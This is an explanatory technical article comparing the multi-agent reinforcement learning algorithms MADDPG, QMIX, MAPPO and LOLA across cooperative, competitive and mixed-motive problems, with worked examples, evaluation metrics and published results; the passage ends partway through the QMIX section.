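# MADDPG, QMIX, MAPPO and LOLA: how their performance depends on the kind of multi-agent problem

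## What are these algorithms compared on, and what counts as doing better?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is anything that observes, acts and receives a numerical reward, such as a robot, a video game character or a simulated firm. MADDPG, QMIX, MAPPO and LOLA are four algorithms for training such agents. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, 2017) trains each agent with a value estimate based on all agents' actions. QMIX (2018) combines a value for each agent into one value for the team. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, 2022) keeps each change to an agent's behaviour small and judges that behaviour with a value estimate that uses information from the whole group. LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness, 2018) makes an agent account for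 how its actions will affect what the other agent learns.

A ranking of the four means little until it is clear what game the agents play and what the score measures.

### Two robots in a corridor

In a simple example, two robots carry parcels along a narrow warehouse corridor, robot A from west to east and robot B from east to west. They can pass each other only at a bay halfway along, where one can step aside. At every time step, each robot moves forward, moves back, steps aside or waits. If they meet head-on, neither gets through.

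The usual model for this is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists its parts: a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, a reward function for each agent, a discount factor, and a distribution over starting states. In the corridor, the state is where the two robots are and which of them holds a parcel. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. With one agent, the model is a Markov decision process, the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning. With several, each agent has its own action and its own reward, and Garrido-Merchán attributes everything hard about the field to these two changes.

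In the strict definition, every agent sees the whole state. Many test environments relax this. For example, a robot whose sensor reaches two cells gets only a partial observation and may need to remember what it saw earlier.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. It may name one action or give a probability to each. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, a delivery worth 1 adds 0.9³ = 0.729 to the return if it comes three steps from now, but only 0.656 if it comes in four, so delay lowers the return. The *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

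Some algorithms learn Q-values and let the agent pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the classic example, nudges its estimate after every step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly, in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ],

where J is the expected return and π_θ(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. In words: make an action more likely in proportion to the return that follows it. Most modern versions pair the policy, called the *actor*, with a learned value estimate, called the *critic*. Suppose the critic values robot A's current position at 0.5. A steps aside, earns nothing, and lands in a position the critic values at 0.7. The move turned out to be worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which beats the estimate by 0.13, so the update makes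 stepping aside more likely there. This is the simple actor-critic rule that Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. The critic matters only during training. Once the robots go to work, the actor alone drives them.

An *on-policy* method, such as MAPPO, learns only from experience produced by its current policy. An *off-policy* method, such as MADDPG or QMIX, can also learn from older experience, which it samples at random from a store called a *replay buffer*. Reusing data means the method needs much less interaction with the environment, but with several learners the old data becomes outdated as the other agents' policies change.

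### Shared, opposed and partly conflicting rewards

Changing only the rewards can turn the same corridor into three different problems. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides multi-agent problems as follows.

In a *cooperative* game all agents share one reward. Both robots get 1 whenever either of them delivers a parcel.

In a *competitive* game, the agents' rewards sum to zero. For example, if there is one parcel in the corridor, the robot that grabs it gets 1 and the other gets −1.

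In a *mixed-motive* game, neither condition holds, and the agents' interests only partly overlap. Each robot earns 1 for its own deliveries. Both benefit when traffic flows, but each does better if the other steps aside.

A small change can move a problem from one class to another. Du and colleagues give the example of a football team whose players start to receive a bonus for each goal they score. Everyone still wants to win, but a player may now shoot when a pass would have been better. A game is called a *social dilemma* when the individual's incentive works directly against the group's.

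Some researchers use "mixed" for team contests. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) applies the term to a chase in which three predators with identical rewards hunt one prey. No predator can gain by failing its partners. A good result in the chase is therefore weak evidence about the corridor with separate earnings, where a robot can gain that way.

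### Why several learners are harder than one

The simplest approach is *independent learning*. Each robot runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards, and treats the other robot as part of the environment.

The problem is *non-stationarity*. Suppose that B, early in training, usually steps aside, so A learns to drive straight ahead. B then learns that it makes fewer deliveries when it steps aside, and stops. A's estimates are now wrong, although the corridor hasn't changed. If B's policy were fixed, A would face an ordinary single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this equivalence is exact, but it fails when both agents learn at once. A's replay buffer also fills up with encounters with outdated versions of B.

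Amato notes that independent Q-learning can still perform well in this setting, even though it has no convergence guarantee. That makes it a natural baseline for the four algorithms.

*Credit assignment* is a separate problem, and it bites hardest when the reward is shared. A delivers a parcel while B sits in the bay, and both receive 1. Perhaps B cleared the way at the right moment, or perhaps B was idle. The reward is the same number either way. An agent can drift into doing nothing while its partner earns for both, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Separate rewards ease this. In exchange, as Du and colleagues point out, mixed-motive games have many poor equilibria in which learning can settle. (An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone.)

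Having one controller choose for every robot becomes harder as the number of robots grows. Two robots with four actions each have 16 joint actions, which is manageable. Ten have 1,048,576, and the controller would need a reliable link to all of them at every step.

MADDPG, QMIX and MAPPO all use a common approach called *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE), in which training uses information from all agents, but each trained agent acts on its own observations. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, remarks that nobody seems to have defined CTDE formally. He takes it to cover any information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack later, such as the true state, the other agents' policies or a joint value estimate. CTDE algorithms can therefore differ a good deal in how much extra information they get during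 training.

Non-stationarity also remains under CTDE. A critic that receives B's action as input can distinguish cases where B gave way from cases where B pushed on, which removes one source of ambiguity. But B's policy keeps changing, so the value of A's actions changes too, and the old data in the buffer is as stale as before.

### Choosing the score

When agents share a reward, researchers report the team's return, or its win rate in games that can be won, and a higher number is better for every agent. But a team trained together may rely on a private convention. One pair of robots may learn that the eastbound robot gives way, and another pair that the westbound one does, and both pairs score perfectly. When a robot from one pair meets a robot from the other in the corridor, they either block each other or both wait. *Cross-play* reveals this problem by pairing agents from separate training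 runs. This test matters if the agents will have to work with others they didn't train with.

In a competitive game, the return from training shows almost nothing about an algorithm's skill, since it depends on how good the opponent was. If both players improve equally, their returns stay flat. Algorithms can instead be compared in head-to-head matches, but the set-up has to be fair. When Lee and colleagues compared algorithms on the video game Pong, they played every pairing and then swapped sides, because the first player always serves, which is an advantage. Even then, the results depend on which algorithms are in the pool, because A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A.

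*Exploitability* avoids the pool altogether. It measures how much the players could gain by switching to a best response, meaning the policy that earns the most against what the other is doing. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) gives the definition in two steps. Player i's incentive to deviate is

δᵢ = (i's payoff from a best response) − (i's payoff now),

with the other player's policy held fixed. The sum of the δᵢ is called NashConv, and exploitability is that sum divided by the number of players. It is zero exactly at equilibrium.

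Suppose the corridor ends in two doors. A wins 1 from B if they choose the same door and loses 1 if they choose different ones. If both pick at random, the average score is 0 and neither can do better, so exploitability is 0. If A picks at random and B always goes left, the average score is still 0, but A could win every time by always going left. A's incentive is then 1, B's is 0, and exploitability is 0.5. We therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone. In a worked zero-sum example from Garrido-Merchán, the learners' distance from equilibrium grew from 0.036 to 1.202 over two thousand steps while the return stayed at zero.

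Papers scale exploitability differently. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the undivided sum as its total exploitability, which for two players is twice the figure above. In large games nobody can compute the best response, so researchers freeze a policy and train an attacker against it, which underestimates exploitability if the attacker is weak. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) trains the attacker with MAPPO.

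Mixed-motive games are where a single number misleads most. Take the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma, and read them as the robots' earnings:

- Both robots give way in turn: A earns 3, B earns 3, together 6.
- A never gives way and B always does: A earns 5, B earns 0, together 5.

A learned to exploit B, which left the group worse off, but a chart of A's return shows only an improvement from 3 to 5.

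Measuring exploitability doesn't solve this problem. If both robots refuse to give way, each earns 1 and neither can gain by yielding alone, so exploitability is zero even though their total is the lowest possible. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) reports the same conflict in experiments on small games, where letting exploitability rise from 0 to 0.1 raised the group's welfare from 0.4 to 1.0.

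The group total is not enough either. Suppose one pair of robots earns 6 and 6, and another earns 13 and 0. The second pair has the higher total, 13 against 12, but one of its robots gets nothing. Papers on social dilemmas therefore tend to report several figures. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses the collective return, the return of the worst-off agent, and the *Nash welfare*, a geometric mean that rises when returns are higher or more equal. The paper's formula gives the equal pair a score of 6 and the unequal pair about 2.7. The paper also averages each agent's return over many episodes, since a single episode cannot show whether the robots take turns giving way or one of them always does it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) likewise reports an equality index alongside total reward. A reader should ask for at least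 the group's welfare and each agent's own return.

The game's settings matter as well as the score. Suppose the robots meet repeatedly, and each gives way until the other refuses once, then refuses from then on. With discount factor γ, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), and refusing now is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as refusing only if γ is at least 1/2. At γ = 0.4 it is worth 5.0, against 5.67 for refusing, and at γ = 0.6 it is worth 7.5, against 6.5. As Garrido-Merchán observes, an experimenter who finds that robots are selfish at 0.4 and cooperative at 0.6 has measured that threshold and learned nothing about the algorithm.

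### Two meanings of "mechanism"

People who write about these algorithms use "mechanism" to mean a part of an algorithm, such as LOLA's look-ahead or the network QMIX uses to combine individual values. They also use it to mean a feature of a game that links the agents' payoffs.

In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) sort twenty mixed-motive games into four *mechanism classes*: interdependence, where agents have a stake in one another's payoffs; trust and reputation; collective action and loyalty, where a group shares what its members produce and each member is tempted to slack; and reciprocity, where agents respond to what their partners did recently. In the trust games, for example, a partner's bad conduct erodes trust at a rate of 0.30 and good conduct builds it at 0.10, so it would take several good acts to repair the damage from one bad one.

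*Mechanism-dependent performance* means that the ranking of the algorithms changes with this feature of the game. For example, MADDPG might beat MAPPO in trust games but lose to it in reciprocity games. If MADDPG led in both, a difference in the size of its lead would not count.

The *reward mode* is a separate setting that determines how payoffs become the learning signal. Pant and Yu use three: an agent's own payoff, its own payoff plus a weighted share of the others', or the group average. In the corridor example, if A learns only from its own payoff, it prefers exploiting B, 5 to 3. If A also counts B's payoff with weight D, taking turns gives it 3 + 3D and exploiting gives it 5, so taking turns wins once D exceeds 2/3. On the group average, taking turns wins by 3 to 2.5. The reward mode can therefore change which behaviour A prefers even when the corridor's payoffs stay the same. If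 a study changes the mechanism and the reward mode together, its results can't show which of them changed the ranking.

### The four algorithms side by side

Not every algorithm can be tested on every problem. QMIX needs a single team reward, so to include it, Lee and colleagues changed the video game Space Invaders to give both players the sum of their individual rewards, which makes it a different game from the original. Du and colleagues present MAPPO as a method for shared rewards, but Lee and colleagues gave each agent its own critic and ran it with opposed rewards too.

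| Algorithm | What it learns | What training needs | Actions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | A policy and a critic for each agent | All agents' observations and actions | Continuous by design; discrete with an adaptation | Shared, opposed or mixed |
| QMIX | A Q-value for each agent and a network that mixes them into a team value | All agents' observations and actions, usually the full state, and the team reward | Discrete | Shared only |
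| MAPPO | A policy for each agent, often one shared by all, and a central value estimate | Observations from all agents, or the full state | Discrete or continuous | Shared in the standard form; others with a critic per agent |
| LOLA | A policy for each agent, updated with the other's next learning step in view | The other agent's policy parameters, or an estimate of them | Discrete in its first tests | Separate reward for each agent; aimed at mixed-motive games |

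## How does MADDPG work, and what did its first tests show?

MADDPG gives each agent its own critic, whose input includes every agent's observations and actions. Lowe, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). They designed it to work with shared, opposed or mixed rewards, and without a differentiable model of the environment or a special communication channel between agents.

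### The algorithm, step by step

MADDPG extends DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a single-agent method for continuous actions such as a speed or a steering angle. A DDPG policy, written μ, outputs one action instead of a set of probabilities. Because the action is continuous, DDPG can calculate how a small change in it would affect the critic's estimate of its value. Training then adjusts the policy to shift its actions in the direction that raises this estimate.

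Suppose the two warehouse robots choose a speed between 0 and 1. Robot A has an actor μ_A(o_A), which takes only A's observation, and a critic Q_A(x, a_A, a_B), where x holds both robots' observations and any other state information available. Robot B has its own actor and critic, so the two can have different rewards. Training repeats these steps:

1. Each robot drives at the speed its actor outputs plus some random noise, which makes it try alternatives.
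2. The replay buffer stores the situation x, both actions, both rewards and the next situation x′.
3. For each agent i, the algorithm draws a random batch of records and computes a target for each one:

   y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′), where a_k′ = μ_k′(o_k′).

   The primes on Q and μ mark *target networks*, which are slow-moving copies of the critics and actors.
4. The critic's parameters change so as to shrink the average of (Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) − y)².
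5. The actor's parameters θᵢ move in the direction

∇J(θᵢ) ≈ average of ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)/∂aᵢ, taken at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ).
6. Each target network moves a small fraction τ of the way towards its corresponding current network.

Suppose A receives no reward on a step and its target critic values the next situation at 0.8. With γ = 0.95, the target is 0.76, so a current estimate of 0.6 should rise. In step 5, suppose A's actor outputs a speed of 0.5 and the critic's slope there is −0.4. The critic would give a slightly lower speed a higher value, so the actor learns to slow down. MADDPG uses target networks because the critic learns from its own estimates, and a target that jumped with every update would make learning unstable. Lowe and colleagues set τ to 0.01.

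In step 5, A's speed comes from its current actor, but B's comes from the buffer, and B might no longer choose it. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this problem with a two-agent game. Each agent picks a number, the reward rises along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and leaving the path brings a small penalty. MADDPG got stuck at a poor solution within 200,000 steps. A variant that took all actions from the current policies and updated them jointly found the best solution. Peng and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the joint update. But if the critic is smooth, the joint gradient is just the agents' separate gradients combined, provided all are measured at current actions, so the outdated actions in the buffer may have caused most of MADDPG's failure.

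Step 3 needs every agent's next action, so training A requires B's policy. In a simulator, that policy is usually available. When it isn't, Lowe and colleagues let A fit a model of B's policy to B's recorded observations and actions. A then no longer needs B's true policy, but it still needs B's observations. In a test with a speaker and a listener, agents with fitted models succeeded as often as agents with the true policies, even though the speaker's model of the listener stayed fairly inaccurate.

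Lowe and colleagues present the need to know other agents' policies as closely tied to having a central critic. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, argue that it comes from MADDPG's particular critic formula. Their counterexample is COMA, a method from the same period that has a central critic but doesn't need other agents' policies. The basic on-policy algorithm that Amato describes avoids the need by waiting for the agents' next actions and using those in the critic's target.

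### Discrete actions and the Gumbel-Softmax

The slope in step 5 doesn't exist if a robot can only move forward, move back, step aside or wait, because there are no actions in between. Lowe and colleagues needed discrete messages in some of their tasks, and for these they used the Gumbel-Softmax, a method from Jang, Gu and Poole's *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016).

Let the policy give probability πᵢ to action i. One exact way to draw an action is to add random noise gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution to each log πᵢ and take the action with the highest total. "Take the highest" has no useful slope, so the Gumbel-Softmax replaces it with a smooth weighting:

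yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/T).

The temperature T controls how close the weights come to choosing a single action. If two actions have totals of 1 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.73 at T = 1, more than 0.999 at T = 0.1, and 0.52 at T = 10. Lowering T makes the gradients erratic, but raising it to smooth them means computing them for a mixture of actions that the agent never takes. In the *straight-through* version, the agent takes the action with the highest total and uses the smooth weights only to compute the gradient. This gradient is biased, meaning it is wrong on average, not just noisy.

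The bias turned out to affect MADDPG's results on some tasks. Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, found from the released code that MADDPG used the straight-through version at T = 1. To test a suggestion from an earlier benchmark that this explained MADDPG's weak results in grid worlds, they tried other gradient estimators and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. They ran nine cooperative tasks with five seeds each. Results changed little on the easier tasks, but in a warehouse with four robots, the best replacement raised the peak return from 2.68 to 4.16, a gain of 55%. A poor MADDPG score on a discrete task may therefore be due more to the gradient estimator than to the central critic.

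### Does knowing everyone's actions make learning stationary?

The main argument for the central critic is that the environment stops shifting once the critic has everyone's actions as input. Lowe and colleagues write it as

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N).

If A pulls into the bay and B drives forward, the robots end up in the same places whether B is a beginner or an expert.

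The equation is correct for the full state, and the algorithm makes use of it. Old records still show accurately how the corridor responds to a pair of actions, and step 3 recomputes the next actions from the target policies. But the equation covers a single step, while the critic estimates a whole return. Suppose A waits in the bay and B has just pulled level. If B's policy is to drive on and clear the way, the next situation is worth 0.8 to A and the target is 0.76. If B later learns to dawdle there, the next situation is worth 0.4 and the target drops to 0.38. The target changes because B's future behaviour differs, even though the state, the two actions and the next state are the same.

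Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the value is non-stationary for both central and local critics, because both estimate the return under the agents' current policies. They still expect a central critic to work better with a moderate number of agents, because its learning targets are less noisy.

Lowe and colleagues also argue from noise in the policy gradient, and their Proposition 1 is meant to show how bad it gets. N agents each choose 0 or 1 with probability one half. In the version that the proof uses, the team earns 1 if everyone chooses 1 and nothing otherwise. A gradient estimate from one trial is zero unless the reward arrives, which happens with probability 0.5^N. That is 1 in 4 for two agents and 1 in 1,024 for ten, so each extra agent halves the chance of a step in the right direction.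 (The proposition as stated rewards the agents whenever they all match. That version fails, because at one half the pull towards all ones exactly cancels the pull towards all zeros. The true gradient is zero and there is no right direction.)

The other 1,023 trials produce no gradient step, rather than one in the wrong direction. The problem is that rewards are rare, and a central critic does not fix this under the ordinary policy gradient. A perfect central critic would output 1 when every agent chooses 1 and 0 otherwise. This is the same as the reward, so the gradient estimate would be zero just as often. A perfect *local* critic would do better. It would give the average value of choosing 1, which is 0.5^(N−1), so every agent that chose 1 would get a small push in the right direction. With ten agents, at least one agent chooses 1 in 1,023 trials out of 1,024. However, learning such a critic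 would itself take many rewarded trials.

Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that, once the critics have converged, central and local critics give the same expected policy gradient, but its variance is at least as large with a central critic. This is because a central critic's estimates vary with the other agents' actions, while a local critic averages over them. The theorems cover on-policy learning with probabilistic policies, so they don't apply directly to MADDPG, whose actors follow the critic's gradient. Still, they count against assuming that a better-informed critic must make policy learning steadier.

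### The first tests

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in simple two-dimensional worlds where agents move among landmarks and sometimes send messages. They used small networks, with two layers of 64 units in most tasks, and averaged the results over 1,000 further iterations after training. They ran 10 seeds for each of the three tasks with a clear line between success and failure, and 3 for each of the others. The tables give averages but no measure of spread.

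In *cooperative communication*, a speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target but cannot move, and a listener can move but doesn't know the target. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG. The rate was 32.0% with DDPG, 24.8% with DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), 20.6% with TRPO (a policy gradient method with limited step sizes), 17.2% with a standard actor-critic, and 13.6% with REINFORCE (the plain policy gradient). A listener that picked a landmark at random would succeed a third of the time, so none of the baselines had learned to communicate usefully. Their listeners typically ignored the speaker and went to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the cause is an inconsistent learning signal, because a speaker that names the right colour still gets a poor reward if the listener goes the wrong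 way.

MADDPG's lead over DDPG was much smaller in *cooperative navigation*, where agents spread out over landmarks without colliding. With three agents, MADDPG averaged 0.209 collisions per episode against DDPG's 0.375, or 44% fewer. With six, it averaged 1.366 against 1.585, or 14% fewer, and the two methods' distances to the landmarks were nearly equal.

In *predator-prey*, three slow predators chase faster prey. The headline comparison is between MADDPG predators chasing DDPG prey, with 16.1 catches per episode, and DDPG predators chasing MADDPG prey, with 10.3. That comparison changes both sides at once. The full results separate them:

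| Predators | Prey | Catches, prey 30% faster | Catches, prey 100% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 11.0 | 0.202 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 10.3 | 0.298 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 16.1 | 0.405 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 9.4 | 0.321 |

Against DDPG prey, MADDPG predators clearly outperformed DDPG predators at the lower speed. Against MADDPG prey, they led by only 11.0 to 10.3, and they caught prey less often than DDPG predators when the prey was twice as fast as the predators. With three seeds, differences of this size may be due to chance.

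The *physical deception* task gives stronger evidence. A team tries to get one member to a target landmark while keeping an adversary away from it. The adversary doesn't know which landmark is the target, so the team does best by covering them all. With two landmarks and a MADDPG adversary, MADDPG teams reached the target in 94.4% of episodes and the adversary reached it in 39.2%. For DDPG teams facing the same kind of adversary, the figures were 68.9% and 59.0%. With four agents and four landmarks, MADDPG teams succeeded in 81.5% of episodes and DDPG teams in 35.7%.

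The pattern was similar in *covert communication*, where Alice uses a secret key to send Bob one of two messages and Eve tries to read it. When all three were trained with MADDPG, Bob decoded 96.5% of messages and Eve decoded 52.1%, close to chance. When Alice and Bob were trained with DDPG instead, Bob decoded 65.3% and Eve 64.3%.

Competing agents can also overfit to the one opponent they train with. To counter this, Lowe and colleagues gave each agent an *ensemble* of two or three sub-policies, each with its own replay buffer, and picked one at random for every episode, so an opponent had to be ready for all of them. The adversaries got most of the benefit. In physical deception, an ensemble adversary spent 5.55 frames at the goal against a single-policy team, compared with 4.25 for a single-policy adversary. In predator-prey, where the prey counts as the adversary, giving the prey an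 ensemble cut catches from 0.201 to 0.125 per episode. Ensembles barely helped the other side. Giving one only to the team in physical deception reduced the adversary's time at the goal from 4.25 to 4.10 frames, and giving one only to the predators raised catches from 0.201 to 0.211 per episode.

None of the baselines had a central critic. DDPG is the closest comparison, since it has the same kind of actor and replay buffer, and MADDPG's better results suggest that the critic's extra input helped in several tasks. But MADDPG gives its critic both the other agents' observations and their actions, and the tests can't show which mattered. They also can't show whether a central critic would have helped as much with an ordinary policy gradient.

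### Where the method stands

Amato writes that MADDPG is "no longer widely used", although other researchers adopted its ideas extensively. He also notes that its actors respond only to the latest observation, so a robot can't remember whether the other one was heading for the bay. Replacing the observation with a history fixes this easily.

The difficulty of scaling to many agents is harder to fix. Each agent has its own critic, and Lowe and colleagues acknowledged that each critic's input grows with the number of agents. They suggested limiting the input to nearby agents, and *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) does this by giving each critic information about only the K closest agents. With a central critic, the policy gradient also gets noisier as the team grows, according to *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

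The replay buffer also remains a weak point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists MADDPG as sensitive to stale replay data, critic overfitting and non-stationarity. In *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning*, Walden, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled recent records more often than old ones and got higher rewards than standard MADDPG in predator-prey. They appear to have trained each version only once, against prey with a fixed policy, so the evidence is weak.

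Later algorithms such as MAPPO also use a central critic. Peng and colleagues kept MADDPG's deterministic actors but replaced the separate critics with one that combines individual values, much as QMIX does. Engineers still use MADDPG, for instance in *Cost Minimization for Space-Air-Ground Integrated Multi-Access Edge Computing Systems* (2025), and researchers still use its original test worlds through PettingZoo, a maintained library of multi-agent environments.

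## How does QMIX work, and which team problems does it get wrong?

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) designed QMIX for teams with a shared reward and discrete actions. Each agent learns values for its own actions and takes the action with the highest value, so QMIX has no actors. During training, a central network combines these values into an estimate of the whole team's value.

### From separate values to a sum

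The simplest approach is independent Q-learning, in which each warehouse robot learns on its own from the shared reward. A single Q-function could instead take every robot's action as input, but the number of joint actions would soon become unmanageable as more robots were added, and a robot that sees only its own end of the corridor couldn't use the function to choose its own action.

VDN (value-decomposition networks, 2017) lies between the two. It assumes that the team's value is a sum:

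Q_tot = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(o_N, a_N).

Training fits the sum to the team's reward, so no agent needs a reward of its own, and each agent maximises the sum by maximising its own term. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out how this divides the credit. If the agents choose independently and try every action, the best-fitting value for agent i is

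Qᵢ(aᵢ) = (average team outcome when i takes aᵢ) − ((N − 1)/N) × (average team outcome overall),

plus a constant that doesn't affect i's choice. An action therefore ranks highly only if the team does better when the agent takes it. A robot that idles in the bay gets no special credit for idling if its partner would have delivered the parcel anyway.

But a sum can't represent an action whose value depends on what the partner does. Rashid and colleagues showed this with a two-step game. Agent 1 first picks one of two payoff tables. In the first table, the team gets 7 whatever the agents do. In the second, it gets 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. After training on random actions, VDN estimated the value of the best pair in the second table at 6.51, so it chose the first table and got 7. QMIX estimated it at 8.00 and got 8.

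### The mixing network

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network. Each agent has its own network, which takes its latest observation and previous action, remembers earlier ones, and outputs a value for each available action. The *mixing network* then takes the values of the chosen actions and computes

h = ELU(|W₁(s)| · (Q₁, …, Q_N) + b₁(s)),

Q_tot = |W₂(s)| · h + b₂(s).

The absolute values keep all the weights at zero or above, but the biases b can be negative. ELU always rises with its input, whereas the more common ReLU is flat for negative inputs, which could cut off the learning signal to every agent.

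The mixing network's weights and biases come from separate networks, called *hypernetworks*, which take the full state s as input. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) explains why s doesn't go straight into the mixing network. If it did, the non-negative weights would force the team's value to rise with every feature of the state, and there is no reason why it should. Hypernetworks let the state change the mixture without this restriction.

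Training draws past episodes from a replay buffer and minimises the average of

(y − Q_tot)², where y = r + γ max Q_tot′(next situation, next actions).

Here r is the team reward and the prime marks a target network. QMIX assigns credit by propagating the error back through the mixing network to all the agents' networks at once. If the mixing weights in some state are 0.5 for the eastbound robot and 2 for the westbound one, the westbound robot's value receives four times as strong a correction. The individual values are therefore only scores for ranking actions, and don't estimate any agent's return. After training, the robots need only their own networks, not the mixing network.

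### Why each agent can choose for itself

*Monotonic mixing* means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

If we start from any joint action and switch agent 1 to the action with the highest Q₁, then Q₁ rises or stays the same, so Q_tot can't fall. The same is true when we switch each of the other agents in turn. We end up with the joint action in which every agent takes its own highest-valued action, and its Q_tot is at least as high as that of the joint action we started from. Since we could have started from any joint action, this one maximises Q_tot.

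For example, suppose the eastbound robot values driving forward at 0.2 and stepping aside at 0.6, while the westbound robot values driving forward at 0.9 and waiting at 0.3. With weights of 0.5 and 2 and no bias, the best pair is "step aside, forward", with a total of 0.5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.1. Other non-negative weights would change this total but never give another pair a higher one. If the eastbound robot's weight were −0.5, driving forward would give the higher total, but the robot would still step aside because it values that action more.

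This also reduces the computation needed for training, because finding the maximum in the target y requires only each agent's best action. Ten robots with four actions each compare 40 values instead of 1,048,576. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name *Individual-Global-Max* for the property that the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action. Monotonic mixing is only one way to guarantee this property. The guarantee applies to the team's estimated values, so if Q_tot is inaccurate, the agents can coordinate on the wrong action.

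### The original StarCraft tests

Rashid and colleagues first tested QMIX in 2018 on six small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controlled one unit on a team of three to nine and saw only what was within that unit's sight range. The opposing team had the same units, controlled by the game's built-in AI at medium difficulty. The agents shared a reward for dealing damage, killing enemy units and winning. Each method had 20 training runs.

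Independent Q-learning never learned to win consistently. VDN matched QMIX in a battle between groups of eight identical marines, where attacking the nearest enemy already worked very well. QMIX's lead was largest in battles with mixed unit types. In two of these, VDN did worse than a fixed rule of attacking the nearest enemy, while QMIX learned to block the enemy's close-combat units so that its long-range units could fire safely.

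VDN doesn't use the full state, so part of QMIX's lead could have come from the extra information. Rashid and colleagues checked this by removing parts of QMIX. Without the state, QMIX did about as well as VDN or slightly better. With the state but only a weighted sum of the agents' values, it fell short of full QMIX in the battles with mixed units, so it needed both the state and the more flexible mixing there. They didn't compare QMIX with MADDPG, and MAPPO didn't exist yet.

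### A game that monotonic mixing gets wrong

Monotonic mixing allows each agent only one ranking of its actions in a given situation, whatever its partners are doing at that moment. In many team problems, the right ranking depends on what the partners do. In the corridor, a robot's best action is to drive forward if the other steps aside, and to step aside if the other drives forward.

That alone needn't cause failure. Suppose the robots get a reward of 1 if exactly one of them gives way and 0 otherwise. The best monotonic fit assigns a value of 1 to one of the two good pairs of actions and 1/3 to the other three pairs. Three of the four values are wrong, but the robots still choose a pair with a reward of 1.

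Failure comes when miscoordination is expensive. Let two agents each choose between actions A, B and C. If both choose A, the team gets 6. If exactly one chooses A, it gets −12. Otherwise it gets 0. Against a partner who chooses A, an agent should rank A first, and against any other partner it should rank A last. QMIX has to commit to one ranking. If training samples all nine pairs equally, the two main candidates are:

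| Pair | Number of pairs | True payoff | Best fit with A last | Best fit with A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1 | 6 | −8.4 | 6 |
| One chooses A | 4 | −12 | −8.4 | −6 |
| Neither chooses A | 4 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Total squared error | | | 259.2 | 288 |

If both agents rank A last, the value of "both A" can't exceed the value of "one A". The true payoffs are in the opposite order, so the closest fit gives all five pairs their average, (6 − 48)/5 = −8.4, with an error of 259.2. If both rank A first, "one A" can't be worth less than "neither", so those eight pairs get their average of −6. This ranking and all the others, including those where the agents disagree about A, have larger errors. The best fit therefore ranks A last, and the team gets 0 instead of 6.

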